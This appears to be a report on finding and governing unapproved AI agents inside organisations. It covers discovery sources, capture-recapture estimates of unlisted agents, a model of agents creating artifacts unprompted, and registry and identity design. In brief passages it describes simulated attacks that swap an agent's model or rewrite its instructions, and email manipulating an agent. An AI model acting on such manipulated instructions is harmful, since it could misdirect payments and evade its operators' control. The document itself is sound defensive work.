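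Researchers have tried to identify agents from the size and timing of encrypted data. Canale and Soulis cite a system called AgentPrint, which identified the agent behind a traffic recording with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no missed cases or false alarms. This approach needs recording equipment on the network and models trained on known agents, and it does not identify the process or user responsible.

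### Sign-in and consent records

An identity provider, such as Entra, is the service people and programs use to sign in. An agent with its own Entra identity is listed there under its own name, so comparing that list with the organisation's inventory shows whether the inventory is missing the agent.

Sign-in logs show what an agent has been doing. Microsoft describes a check that searches the last 30 days of each agent identity's logs for evidence that its users sign in through Entra. If the check finds none, the agent may still sign people in some other way or let them in without any sign-in, so its owner has to check. An agent that runs only at the end of each quarter could also have no sign-ins in a 30-day window.

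Consent records can point to agents that have no identity of this kind. When an employee allows an outside application to read a mailbox through OAuth, the directory stores the permission. A team can look for unfamiliar applications with access to mail or files and find out what they do. The record gives the application's name and permissions, but a calendar tool and an agent can have the same permissions. The record may also be out of date because, according to Microsoft, permissions remain in the directory after an agent's identity is disabled.

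These logs take little effort to search if the organisation already keeps them, but they miss the invoice agent when it uses the analyst's token. An API key issued by a separate cloud service may never appear in the identity provider.

### Agent lists of cloud and office platforms

Platforms for building agents keep their own records, which are the most dependable source for the agents they cover. Microsoft claims in *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)* that it can detect every custom agent an organisation has built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents without much programming. This requires either an Agent 365 licence or licences for both Copilot Studio and Defender for Cloud Apps. A wider Microsoft inventory also includes agents built in Microsoft's Foundry, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Microsoft says the list in the Microsoft 365 admin centre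 shows who published and who owns each agent, so the security team knows who to ask.

Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, can also collect lists of agents from other companies' platforms. In November, Microsoft (2026) named Salesforce, Databricks, Snowflake, ServiceNow and SAP among the platforms whose agents will receive an Entra identity automatically. The rollout is due to finish in December. An administrator must first connect each platform, so the security team has to know which platforms are in use. If the sales department builds agents in Salesforce, for example, they can't appear until the security team knows about it and Salesforce is connected.

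Microsoft describes one of its tables as a "complete inventory of your Agent 365 agents", so it is complete only for agents registered in Agent 365. It would leave out an agent in a cloud account that a team opened on its own. A script on a rented server may appear in the cloud provider's records only as a server. The invoice agent is also missing, because the analyst did not build it on any of these platforms.

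### Code repositories and stored secrets

An agent can leave evidence in a shared code repository, such as a configuration file, a reference to a model provider's software library, or changes submitted under its name. Romain Robbes and colleagues, whom Canale and Soulis cite, estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects used coding agents. Some projects contain their own lists of MCP servers. Agent Detector reads only the lists in a user's personal folders, so a repository search can find servers that the laptop scan misses.

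Searching repositories can miss working agents whose code was never stored in one, such as the invoice script that the analyst keeps on a laptop and has no reason to share. It can also turn up agents that nobody has run for a year. The search takes more judgement than reading a platform's list, because many programs use a model only to summarise text, and somebody has to check whether the code lets the model choose actions.

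Stored API keys can also help find agents. Organisations often keep these keys in a central vault, and a key for a model provider suggests that some program calls a model. The vault may also show who requested the key and which programs retrieve it. Keys on laptops can help too, and Agent Detector records the name of the setting that holds a key, but not the key itself. This method can miss agents that use a local model, which may need no key, and a key shared by five programs does not show which of them is an agent.

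### Purchasing records and asking staff

An expense claim for a monthly subscription to a commercial model, or a growing bill from a model provider, can reveal an agent that technical searches have missed. Contracts are especially useful for finding agents built into a supplier's service, because those agents run on the supplier's computers and leave few traces on the customer's. The finance department already has these records, but matching a charge to a program takes time, and one payment may cover hundreds of agents or none.

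Searching contracts and accounts misses free tools because they produce no bill. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. They also cite a McKinsey survey in which nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it internally. Building software internally leaves fewer contracts to search. A supplier may also add an agent to a service the organisation already buys, and the accounts won't show it unless the price changes.

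Asking the accounts department what it has automated may be the quickest way to find the invoice agent. The person who set up an agent can explain its purpose better than any technical source, and can often become its owner.

People do not always admit to using AI, though. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 61% had avoided revealing when they used it, and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's rules. These figures cover all AI use, including pasting text into a chatbot, so they do not show how many people would conceal an agent. Others would leave agents out by mistake, because some employees do not think of a script as an agent, and an agent can start other programs without its user noticing. Canale and Soulis argue that unapproved tools could multiply if agents create them faster than the organisation retires them.

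A survey takes everyone's time and goes out of date quickly. People also need to be able to answer safely, because an analyst who expects a reprimand has good reason to keep quiet. How the organisation treats the first few agents it finds will affect how many people mention theirs later.

### Blocking an agent or informing its user

A team that finds an unapproved agent can stop it, tell its user about the rules, or do both. Microsoft has moved faster on finding agents than on stopping them. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced discovery and blocking on Windows devices, starting with OpenClaw. By late August, its Shadow AI page could detect seven agents, but administrators could still block only OpenClaw there (Microsoft, 2026). According to an earlier version of the page, the block is a policy sent to the organisation's managed Windows devices and can take between 15 minutes and eight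 hours to apply. It covers common ways of running OpenClaw, so the agent may still run in other ways.

Agent Detector warns users about unapproved agents but never blocks anything. When it finds an unapproved agent with enough confidence, it opens a window that lists the user's tools, marks which ones are approved and links to the organisation's AI policy. The user has to tick a box to close the window, which returns with every hourly scan until the agent is gone. Canale and Soulis give three reasons for this design. Blocking may push people towards personal devices and other places where the organisation cannot find the agent. Most users mean well and may not know that a policy exists. Other products can already block programs and websites, so the detector can pass its evidence to them.

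The first reason is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model by Dare Bello and John Hastings in which banning employees' own AI tools left nearly as much risk as doing little. A model's result depends on its assumptions, and neither paper followed real employees after a ban. The test on one laptop also did not measure whether anyone stops using an agent after seeing the notice. Because the notice repeats every hour, people may soon dismiss it without reading it, and Canale and Soulis expect organisations to want it less often.

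A notice also leaves the agent running. That seems acceptable for an unapproved coding assistant on a machine with little access, whose user can switch to an approved one. But the invoice agent can send money to the wrong supplier before the analyst responds to the notice. Stopping its payments before talking to the analyst would be safer. If the team then explains how to get the agent approved, the analyst has less reason to set it up again elsewhere. In November, Microsoft also announced controls that restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee's own access. Those controls need to tell the agent from the employee, which they can't do when the agent uses the employee's credentials.

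Informing users also matters for privacy, because scanning for agents reveals what employees do. Agent Detector keeps the names of tools and services and does not read prompts, conversations or file contents. But an hourly record of which tools are active forms a timeline of when a person works with an agent. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and advise organisations to decide how long to keep the findings and who may search them.

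Other products collect much more than Agent Detector. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company Lanai installs software on employees' devices that analyses prompts and responses as they occur, to prevent sensitive data from leaking. Unlike Agent Detector, this software can show what an employee has told the AI. It also processes everything the employee types into the AI, including anything personal. An organisation that only wants to know which agents it has does not need that much information.

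The law may limit which discovery methods an employer can use. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for scanning employees' laptops and may collect only the data the scan's purpose requires. Canale and Soulis think the usual basis would be the employer's legitimate interest in security, because employees can rarely refuse consent freely. If an employee ticks a box about the scan, that therefore counts as having received information, not as consent. Canale and Soulis also advise employers to assume that an hourly scan of every laptop needs a formal assessment of its effects on privacy. French law also requires employers to tell staff about the scanning tool beforehand and, in companies with at least 50 employees, to consult the works council.

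Microsoft's deployment guidance, which Canale and Soulis quote, says its scans are silent and that "end users are not notified or affected". An employer could still announce the scans, and in France it would have to. Telling people first may prompt a few to remove an agent before the scan finds it, but it may also prompt the accounts analyst to mention the invoice script.

### Which sources reveal which agents

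The table matches five common kinds of agent to the sources most likely to reveal them. It is meant for an organisation that can scan its own laptops and access its network, sign-in and finance records.

| Kind of agent | Best sources | Other useful leads | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | Endpoint scan | Network records, configuration files in repositories, subscriptions | Personal devices and tools too new for the catalogue |
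| Desktop agent | Endpoint scan | Network records, consent to read mail or files, subscriptions | Personal devices and free tools that leave no bill |
| Home-made script | Asking staff; an endpoint scan that recognises model services | Network records, repositories, stored keys, model providers' bills | Scripts that run briefly or use a borrowed credential |
| Agent hosted in the cloud | The platform's agent list | Sign-in logs, repositories, stored keys, cloud bills | Platforms and accounts that nobody has connected |
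| Agent inside a purchased service | Contracts and questions to the supplier; the service's agent list, if it has one | Consent records, sign-in logs, staff who use the service | Agents that the supplier adds after the purchase |

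## Estimating how many agents are still missing from the list

A security team that has searched its laptops, logs and invoices for agents cannot tell from the resulting list alone how many are still missing. Published counts and surveys are of limited help. The team can learn more by checking how many agents appear in more than one of its own sources.

### The customer that approved 300 agents and found 18,000

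Columbus reports that CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened a September 2026 keynote with the example of a Fortune 500 customer that had approved 300 agents and found 18,000. The customer had switched on agent discovery in August, and all 18,000 appeared on the first day. The keynote introduced Falcon Guardian, the product that had counted the agents, so CrowdStrike had good reason to choose a dramatic example.

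Subtracting the 300 approvals from the 18,000 agents gives the number of unapproved agents, 17,700, only if both figures count the same thing. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the 17,700 were shadow AI, meaning AI that people use without approval. In its product announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) described customers as permitting "agent types", while discovery shows where agents are running and who is using them. If the 300 approvals were for types and each type had 60 installations, the customer could have had 18,000 approved installations and no shadow AI. If each approval covered a single installation, almost all of the 18,000 were unapproved.

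Three hundred would be a lot of types, though, given that Microsoft's scan recognises 23 agents and Agent Detector's catalogue covers 39 tools. But the 18,000 included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which a large company might approve for thousands of programmers at once. The number of unapproved agents could therefore be anywhere between a handful and 17,700.

Other CrowdStrike figures depend just as much on what is being counted. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* reports 1,800 different AI applications on customers' devices but nearly 160 million installations, or about 89,000 per application. CrowdStrike has also told investors that there are roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research that it didn't identify. At that rate, 18,000 agents would belong to 200 employees, far fewer than a Fortune 500 company normally has, so the two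 figures almost certainly count different things.

### What the surveys measured

Surveys cover many more organisations, but respondents can report only the agents they know about.

The 21% figure that Valenzuela cites comes from an online survey of 285 IT and security professionals, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) gives the full results: 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry or inventory, 32% kept one that was not real-time, 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure.

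An organisation with a live list of the agents in its identity provider would count towards the 21%, even if that list missed every script like the invoice agent. The alliance also saw signs that respondents disagreed about what an autonomous agent is.

A second survey is more relevant to missing agents. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 418 responses for Token Security, which sells agent discovery and helped write the questions. In the past year, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they had not known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. At least half of all respondents must therefore have been highly confident even though they had discovered unknown agents in the past year (68 + 82 − 100 = 50).

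This need not be a contradiction, although the alliance treats it as one. A team that searches thoroughly will find unknown agents and may then have good grounds for confidence. A report of no unknown agents may only mean that the team never looked. The press release's headline, that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, also overstates the answers, since an agent that somebody has discovered is no longer unknown. The most useful detail may be that these agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting (51%), the category the invoice agent belongs to.

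JumpCloud's *The Agentic IAM Pulse Report* (2026) found that 68% of chief information officers believed their agents were fully integrated into formal identity and access management (IAM) policies, compared with 35% of IT managers and team leads. This often-quoted gap comes from a question about policy, which an organisation could answer yes to for all the agents it knows about while missing hundreds of others.

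JumpCloud, which sells identity management, surveyed 261 decision-makers at American and British organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees. It reports a margin of error of 6.1 percentage points for the whole sample but does not say how many respondents were CIOs. If there were only 20, the margin on their 68% would be about 20 points. Even then, sampling error probably would not explain the 33-point gap between CIOs and managers, but the two groups may have worked at different companies, so the gap does not show that managers knew of agents their own CIO had overlooked.

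JumpCloud's respondents reported an average of 15.8 agents interacting with their systems. Their companies are smaller than CrowdStrike's customer, but the gap between 15.8 and 18,000 also suggests that survey respondents think of agents their organisation set up deliberately, while a scan counts every coding tool.

Only one of these figures comes close to measuring coverage. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's study of customers using its discovery product, which found that security teams knew about roughly a third of their organisation's AI footprint. That footprint includes more than agents, and the vendor could count only what its product found, so the true share was lower if the product missed anything.

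### Estimating the total from two lists

An organisation can estimate its total number of agents with capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably took about 40% of the fish in the lake.

Two searches for agents can take the place of the two catches. Suppose endpoint scans find 400 agents, consent logs find 250, and 100 appear in both. The scans found 100 of the 250 agents in the consent logs, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all agents, then 400 is 40% of the total:

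estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 400 × 250 / 100 = 1,000

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of agents on both. The table shows where the 1,000 agents would be, with the estimated figures in italics.

| | In consent logs | Not in consent logs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by scans | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Not found by scans | 150 | *450* | *600* |
| Total | 250 | *750* | *1,000* |

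The two searches found 550 different agents between them, so about 450 of the estimated 1,000 are still missing from the list. If the team lists all 550, its coverage is 55%, and reviewers who catch 80% of the bad permissions they see would remove 44% of all bad permissions.

The formula becomes erratic when the overlap is small. If the lists contained 40 and 25 agents with 10 in common, the estimate would be 100, but one match more or fewer would change it to 91 or 111. With no matches at all, the formula divides by zero. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies to links in a citation graph, avoids this:

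(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For the larger lists, the estimate is about 996, with the usual 95% interval of roughly 870 to 1,120. That interval accounts for chance in which agents each search found, but not for errors in the assumptions.

### When both searches miss the same agents

Zander, Andrew and Armitage (2017), in *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many internet addresses were in use. They list the method's four usual assumptions: each item has the same identifier in every source, every source draws on the same population, all items are equally easy to find, and appearing in one source does not change an item's chance of appearing in another. They expect almost any real application to violate the last two.

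Agents vary in how easy they are to find. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, of which 500 are commercial products and 500 are home-made scripts. The scans find 70% of the products but only 10% of the scripts, for a total of 400 agents. The consent logs find 45% of the products and 5% of the scripts, for a total of 250. The two lists are as long as before, but both consist mostly of products, so they share about 160 agents instead of 100. The estimate falls to 400 × 250 / 160 = 625.

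The team has now found 490 agents and believes that about 135 are missing, but the true number missing is 510. Both searches are bad at finding scripts, so their results overlap heavily, which makes it look as if they have found nearly everything.

Estimating products and scripts separately would correct the error in principle, but only two or three scripts would appear on both lists. The estimate for scripts is 625 with two matches and 417 with three, so the team would learn little except that it had missed most of the scripts.

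Sources that cover different places, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If the team compared 400 agents found on laptops with 250 found on a cloud platform, and five were on both lists, the formula would give 20,000 agents in total. The overlap is small because most laptop agents could never appear on the platform's list. The method requires sources that can each find the same agents, but for unrelated reasons.

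Some agents cannot appear in any source. Zander and colleagues give the example of a printer behind a firewall that neither contacts the internet nor responds to other machines, and they leave such devices out of their estimate. The invoice agent may likewise be missing from the estimated 450, because the consent logs do not record it and the scans may not recognise it.

### When the records do not match

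Agents are harder to match across sources than internet addresses, which look the same in every log. An agent might appear as a Python process on a numbered laptop in one source and as "Invoice Helper" with access to a mailbox in another, so somebody has to decide whether the two records refer to the same agent.

If the team overlooks 20 of the 100 true matches, the estimate rises to 400 × 250 / 80 = 1,250. The team also counts those 20 agents twice, so it believes it has found 570 agents and 680 are missing. If it instead makes 25 false matches, the estimate falls to 800. Matching by user and device would create many false matches on programmers' laptops, where one person may run several agents.

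Entries that are not agents also distort the estimate. If 50 of the 250 applications in the consent logs were calendar tools, the correct estimate would be 400 × 200 / 100 = 800, not 1,000. Permissions left over from agents that no longer run have the same effect. The team can reduce this problem by taking both lists from the same month and removing agents that were inactive that month.

### How well the method has worked elsewhere

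Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, when Stephen Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found in a document as a separate catch. They could not check their estimates because they did not know the true number of defects in their 13 review sessions. Briand and colleagues later put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents before the inspections, so they could compare the estimates with the correct number.

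Two inspectors are usually too few for a suitable estimate, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four. With more sources, an analyst can also relax some assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the available models by whether they allow bugs to vary in how easy they are to find and testers to vary in how well they find them.

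For network assets, the best evidence comes from Zander and colleagues. They combined nine sources, including website logs and responses to automated probes, using statistical models that account for some sources tending to find the same addresses. The sources contained 842 million addresses, and the researchers estimated a total of about 1.2 billion. They checked the method on seven networks whose operators supplied their own figures. The estimates were up to ten times closer to those figures than the observed counts were. At least five sources contributed substantial numbers of addresses for each network, and many organisations have fewer sources than that for their agents.

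No published study appears to have used the method to count an organisation's AI agents. In the closest study, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used it to count agents' actions. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system and repeatedly shut down the components that delivered two of its logs. A third source showed the system's final state. Theodoro excluded 23 runs for technical faults. In the remaining 277, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions 269 times with all three sources, but only 10 times with just the two logs. Both logs had lost records in the same outages, so comparing them revealed little about what both had missed.

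Bad matching caused similar errors in Theodoro's simulations. In one environment, the interval contained the true number about 95% of the time when records were linked by exact identifiers, but only 40% of the time when they were matched by what the action did. The error was not visible in the output. Theodoro therefore advises checking how the sources work before trusting an estimate. For agents, that means checking whether a third source, such as staff interviews, could find the scripts that scans and consent logs both miss.

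A security team could also use Briand's approach by setting up 20 harmless test agents of several kinds, without telling the people who run the searches, and counting how many the searches find. If they find eight, the searches probably find about 40% of such agents. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of agent that the team did not think to build, but it doesn't require two independent sources.

### Could the number of unlisted agents keep growing?

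An estimate of 450 missing agents applies to a single month, and employees keep creating new ones. Canale and Soulis built a simple model of this growth that counts unapproved artifacts, meaning the scripts, automations, MCP servers and other things that agents leave behind. Only some of these artifacts are agents, but those can create more artifacts without being asked.

If *X* is the number of artifacts this month, next month's number is

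(1 − *δ* + *σφ*) × *X* + *ρA*

- *δ* is the share of artifacts that the organisation retires or people abandon each month.
- *φ* is the share of artifacts that are agentic, and *σ* is the number of new artifacts each of those creates per month.
- *A* is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, and *ρ* is the number of artifacts each of them creates per month with its help.

In their illustration, each employee who uses unapproved agents creates half an artifact a month, and existing artifacts create new ones equal to 10% of the stock each month (*σφ* = 0.10). If a company has 100 such employees and 1,000 artifacts, the employees add 50 artifacts a month and the existing artifacts add 100. If the company also retires 15% of its artifacts each month, it removes 150, and the total stays at 1,000.

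If the company retires only 5%, it removes 50 and the total rises to 1,100. The total reaches 1,205 the next month and about 2,600 after a year. It never levels off, because existing artifacts produce new ones faster than the company removes them. In the model, the total grows without limit whenever *σφ* is greater than *δ*, however few employees there are.

Even with *δ* above the threshold, the company stabilises at 1,000 artifacts, or ten per employee. That is ten times the level Canale and Soulis calculate for older kinds of shadow IT. They conclude that an organisation also has to slow the creation of artifacts, for example by offering approved alternatives or limiting what agents may install.

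All these numbers are illustrative. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *σ*, the rate at which agentic artifacts create others without a person involved, and they do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold. Growth in a real company would run into limits that the model leaves out, such as computing budgets and a shortage of useful tasks. But the model also leaves out artifacts created by approved agents, which can still write scripts that nobody has listed.

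A company could estimate how quickly agents create artifacts by recording whether a person or an agent created each one it finds. If agents create 100 artifacts a month in a stock of 1,000, the company needs to retire more than 10% a month to stay below the threshold. But it can count only the artifacts it has found, and those that agents create unprompted may be among the hardest to find.

### Measures a team can track

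Most teams will not fit a statistical model every month, but they can follow a few simpler figures.

One measure is the share of agents found in a new search that were already registered. If a search finds 40 agents and 12 are in the registry, the share is 30%. This is capture-recapture with the registry as the first catch, so it has the same weaknesses. The share also rises automatically if the team repeats the same scan, because agents registered after one scan count as registered in the next. Checking a fresh random sample of employees gives a less biased figure, but with only 40 agents it could still be too high or too low by about 14 percentage points. The team should also compare the same 40 agents with its inventory, since some may be known but not approved.

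The team can also measure the time from an agent's first activity to its listing. If the invoice agent made its first payment on 3 March and the team listed it on 12 May, the delay was 70 days. The date of first activity may come from the laptop's history, a payment record or the model provider's first bill. Controls Assessment Specification's *Establish and Maintain Detailed Enterprise Asset Inventory*, a general standard for devices, calls for reviewing the inventory at least twice a year. If a team found new agents only at twice-yearly reviews, the average delay would be at least three months.

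The average delay between an agent's start and its listing can mislead in both directions. It leaves out the worst cases, because agents that nobody has found have no listing date. It also jumps when a team uncovers a group of two-year-old scripts, even though the list has improved. Grouping agents by the month they started, instead of the month the team found them, makes it easier to see whether new agents are reaching the list sooner.

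The share of listed agents without an owner is the easiest figure to calculate, but a team could reduce it to zero just by entering "IT department" beside every agent. In JumpCloud's survey, 47% of organisations left responsibility for agents' actions to IT by default. The team should therefore count an agent as owned only if the entry names a person who still works at the organisation and can explain what the agent does. By that standard, the invoice agent has no owner until the analyst or somebody else in accounts agrees to take responsibility for it.

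## Giving each agent an identity, an owner and a place in the registry

Once the security team has found the invoice agent and added it to the inventory, somebody has to decide whether the company wants an agent that pays suppliers. The company can approve and register the agent, replace it, or retire it.

### Approve, replace or retire

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also advises organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping processes that have little value.

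Taken literally, this would rule out much of what organisations want agents for. The use cases that Booth and colleagues suggest for NIST's own project include an agent that analyses security data and acts on it, which they admit carries elevated risk. The invoice agent is not low-risk either, since it can send money to the wrong supplier.

The company may not need an agent for this job. If most suppliers send invoices in a fixed electronic format, an ordinary script can match them to orders, and anyone who reads the script can see what it will do. An approved accounting product might also do the work.

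If the company retires the agent, somebody has to delete the script and also cancel or change the key for the model provider and any password the analyst found in a shared folder. These still work after the script is gone. It also helps to keep the agent in the inventory, marked as retired and with the reason, in case a colleague has a copy.

Suppose the accounts department makes a good case for keeping the agent, and the company approves a version with narrower permissions. The agent may read invoices, compare them with orders and draft payments, but a person must release the money. This follows the agencies' advice that a person should approve an agent's high-impact actions beforehand.

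### What a registry entry contains

The table shows what the registry might hold for the narrower invoice agent, which the team first listed on 12 May.

| Field | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | The accounts analyst, with the accounts manager as deputy |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to orders and draft payments for a person to release |
| Model and tools | The approved version of one hosted model; tools to read the invoice mailbox, look up suppliers and orders, and draft a payment |
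| Credentials | A certificate of its own, renewed daily; a key for the model provider, kept in the company's vault |
| Permissions | Read the invoice mailbox, supplier records and orders; create draft payments; no access to change bank details |
| Parent agent | None; it may not start other agents |
| Expiry date | 26 November, six months after approval, unless the owner renews it |

Infosys' article *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* also includes a risk tier, which would be useful here because an agent that drafts payments deserves closer review than one that books meeting rooms.

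The purpose has to be specific enough for a reviewer to compare it with the agent's permissions. "Helps the accounts team" would justify almost any access. With the purpose in the table, a reviewer would know something was wrong if they found that the agent could change a supplier's bank details.

The credentials field should record where each key is stored, never the key itself. Otherwise anyone who could read the registry could act as any agent in it.

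The registry entry should include the agent's model and tools because an agent can change completely while its certificate stays the same. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated attacks that swapped an agent's model for another. Checking the agent's key and certificate stopped none of these attacks, while comparing the running model with the approved one stopped all of them. Another simulated attack rewrote the agent's standing instructions. Without a check, it failed only 27% of the time, when the model refused to comply. Checking the instructions against a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, stopped the attack every time.

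These checks were easy to perform because they ran inside the same program as the agents and had direct access to what was running. A company that uses a hosted model can usually record only the provider's version name for the model, but it can still record a hash of its own instructions to the agent.

An agent's credential doesn't have to contain all of this information. Some proposals include the model, its provider and its capabilities, but Nguyen and Husain's certificates have only six fields (identifier, organisation, role, issuer, validity period and signature) because their checks on the certificate require no others. Keeping the owner's name in the registry also lets the company change it without issuing a new certificate.

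### What the six agencies advise on identity

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal", a party with its own identity backed by its own cryptographic keys or certificates. When an agent calls a service or another agent, both sides should prove who they are. The registry should tie each identity to the roles it may perform. The organisation can then refuse unlisted agents and keys, and reconcile the registry with the agents that are running.

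Suppose the registry lists 300 agents, a search finds 320 running, and 280 appear in both. The team must approve, replace or retire the 40 running agents that have no entry. It must also investigate the 20 entries with no running agent, because their credentials may still work. The 280 matches need some checking too, since an agent may have gained a new tool after its approval.

The agencies do not say how often to make this comparison, and its value depends on how thorough the search is. Their advice on identity is mainly for developers, though they suggest that vendors and operators also consult it when they source agents. The accounts analyst is a developer in this sense but is unlikely to read government guidance before automating some invoices. The company therefore has to make registration part of getting access, for example by issuing keys for model providers only to registered agents.

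### Four identities for the same agent

The company has four main choices for how the invoice agent identifies itself to the payments system.

#### The analyst's own token

Many agents start as a script that runs on a person's own token, because this takes no preparation. If an analyst runs an agent this way from a laptop, the log shows only the analyst. Cancelling the token signs the analyst out too, and the agent can resume as soon as the analyst copies a new token into the script. To stop only the agent, the security team has to go to the laptop.

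#### A token that names both

OAuth token exchange lets the analyst delegate some access to the agent without the agent posing as the analyst. The company first registers the agent with its authorisation server, and the analyst agrees to what the agent may do. The agent then receives a token whose "sub" field identifies the analyst and whose "act" field identifies the agent. The payments system can log both identities, and the company can withdraw the agent's access without affecting the analyst's.

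For this to work, the authorisation server must support the exchange, and every service must read the second field, because a service that ignores it will log only the analyst. Somebody must also be available to consent, but an agent may start work long after its user has gone home. *AI Identity* describes a variant in which the identity provider sends an approval request to the user's phone, but expresses doubt that this can keep up with agents that need approval often.

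The token works well for one step of delegation. For longer chains, where the agent passes work to a second agent and that agent passes it to a third, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along the way trace the authority back to the analyst.

#### A service account

Creating a service account is quick, and almost every older system accepts one. If the invoice agent shares an account with three other programs, the team cannot tell from the log which of them acted, and cancelling the account stops all four. If the agent has its own account, the team can identify its actions in the log and close the account without affecting anything else. The weakness is the password. Somebody has to store and change it, and anyone who copies it can use the account.

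#### A cryptographic identity of its own

A workload identity lets a running program prove which program it is without a stored password. The main standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and its reference implementation is SPIRE. *AI Identity* explains how both work.

An administrator records how to recognise the invoice agent, for example by the server account it runs under and a fingerprint of its software package. When the agent requests an identity, a small SPIRE helper program on the same server checks those properties directly instead of relying on what the agent reports. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate with the agent's name on it. The agent and the payments system then exchange certificates and set up an encrypted connection. Another program on the server that made the same request would fail the check.

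The team can now tell from the log which agent acted, and even which running copy if each copy has its own certificate. It can also cancel the agent's identity without affecting the analyst's. *Designing IAM for AI Agents* (Kalyanasundaram, 2026) counts this among the main benefits of a separate identity, because the people who use an agent can keep working when somebody suspends it.

It is also the most work, because the company has to run the identity service and configure the payments system to accept the service's certificates. The invoice agent would probably have to move from the laptop to a managed server, because on the laptop it runs under the same user account as everything else the analyst opens. Large companies can do this. *AI Identity* reports that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production.

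A workload identity proves only which program is running. It does not define what the program is allowed to do, and it cannot show whether an email has manipulated the model into doing something it shouldn't.

| Identity | What the log shows | What the company can revoke alone | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's token | The analyst | Nothing; the analyst loses the session too | Almost none |
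| Token naming both | The analyst and the agent | The agent's access on the analyst's behalf | Moderate: register the agent and adapt each service |
| Shared service account | The account | Nothing; every program on the account stops | Little at first |
| Service account for one agent | The agent's account | The agent | Little at first, then a password to protect and change |
| Separate cryptographic identity | The agent, and possibly the running copy | The agent, or one copy of it | Most: an identity service, managed hosting and services that accept certificates |

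The invoice agent works for the whole department and starts whenever an invoice arrives, so a separate identity suits it best. An agent that searches one person's mailbox on request should have a token that names both the agent and that person, so that it never sees more than the person may see. The two approaches also work well together, because an agent can use its own certificate to prove its identity in the token exchange.

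According to figures that *AI Identity* cites, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as parties with their own identity, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An organisation with hundreds of agents on shared keys would gain a lot just by giving each agent its own account, and could reserve cryptographic identities for agents that handle money or personal data.

Whichever identity the company chooses, it also has to remove the old access. If the script still contains the analyst's token, the agent can keep entering payments under the analyst's name even though the new certificate works.

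### From research proposals to a NIST project

Researchers were working on these identities before standards bodies took them up. Nguyen and Husain describe an early proposal by South and colleagues to extend OAuth so that a user could give an agent limited authority and later revoke it, with a record of who had authorised what. Others proposed digital identifiers that an agent could carry between organisations and that no central authority had to issue. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, published a white paper with South (2025) as lead editor. The paper described what existing standards could already do for agents and listed delegation and agents' own identities among the unsolved problems.

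In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues that proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations. The paper consists mostly of questions, such as whether the information in an agent's identity should last or disappear when the task ends, and whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware or software. The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems at once, and could keep those accounts consistent with a registry. NIST plans to set up and test commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practice guide based on them.

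The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session on what NIST learned from them. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company, replied that every agent needs a unique identifier within the environment where it runs. The company would tie each agent's identity and permissions to that environment, much as SPIFFE ties an identity to a running program.

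NIST's August blog post, which drew on the responses, reported broad agreement that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, and in October it published a second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

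The project itself has moved more slowly. By mid-November, the NCCoE had published a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub, but it was still collecting comments to help it draft a project description. It now accepts comments with no deadline. The practice guide is therefore still far from ready, and an organisation that registers its agents this winter will have to choose its own fields and identities. The US government has no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities either, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

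### Sub-agents that live for seconds
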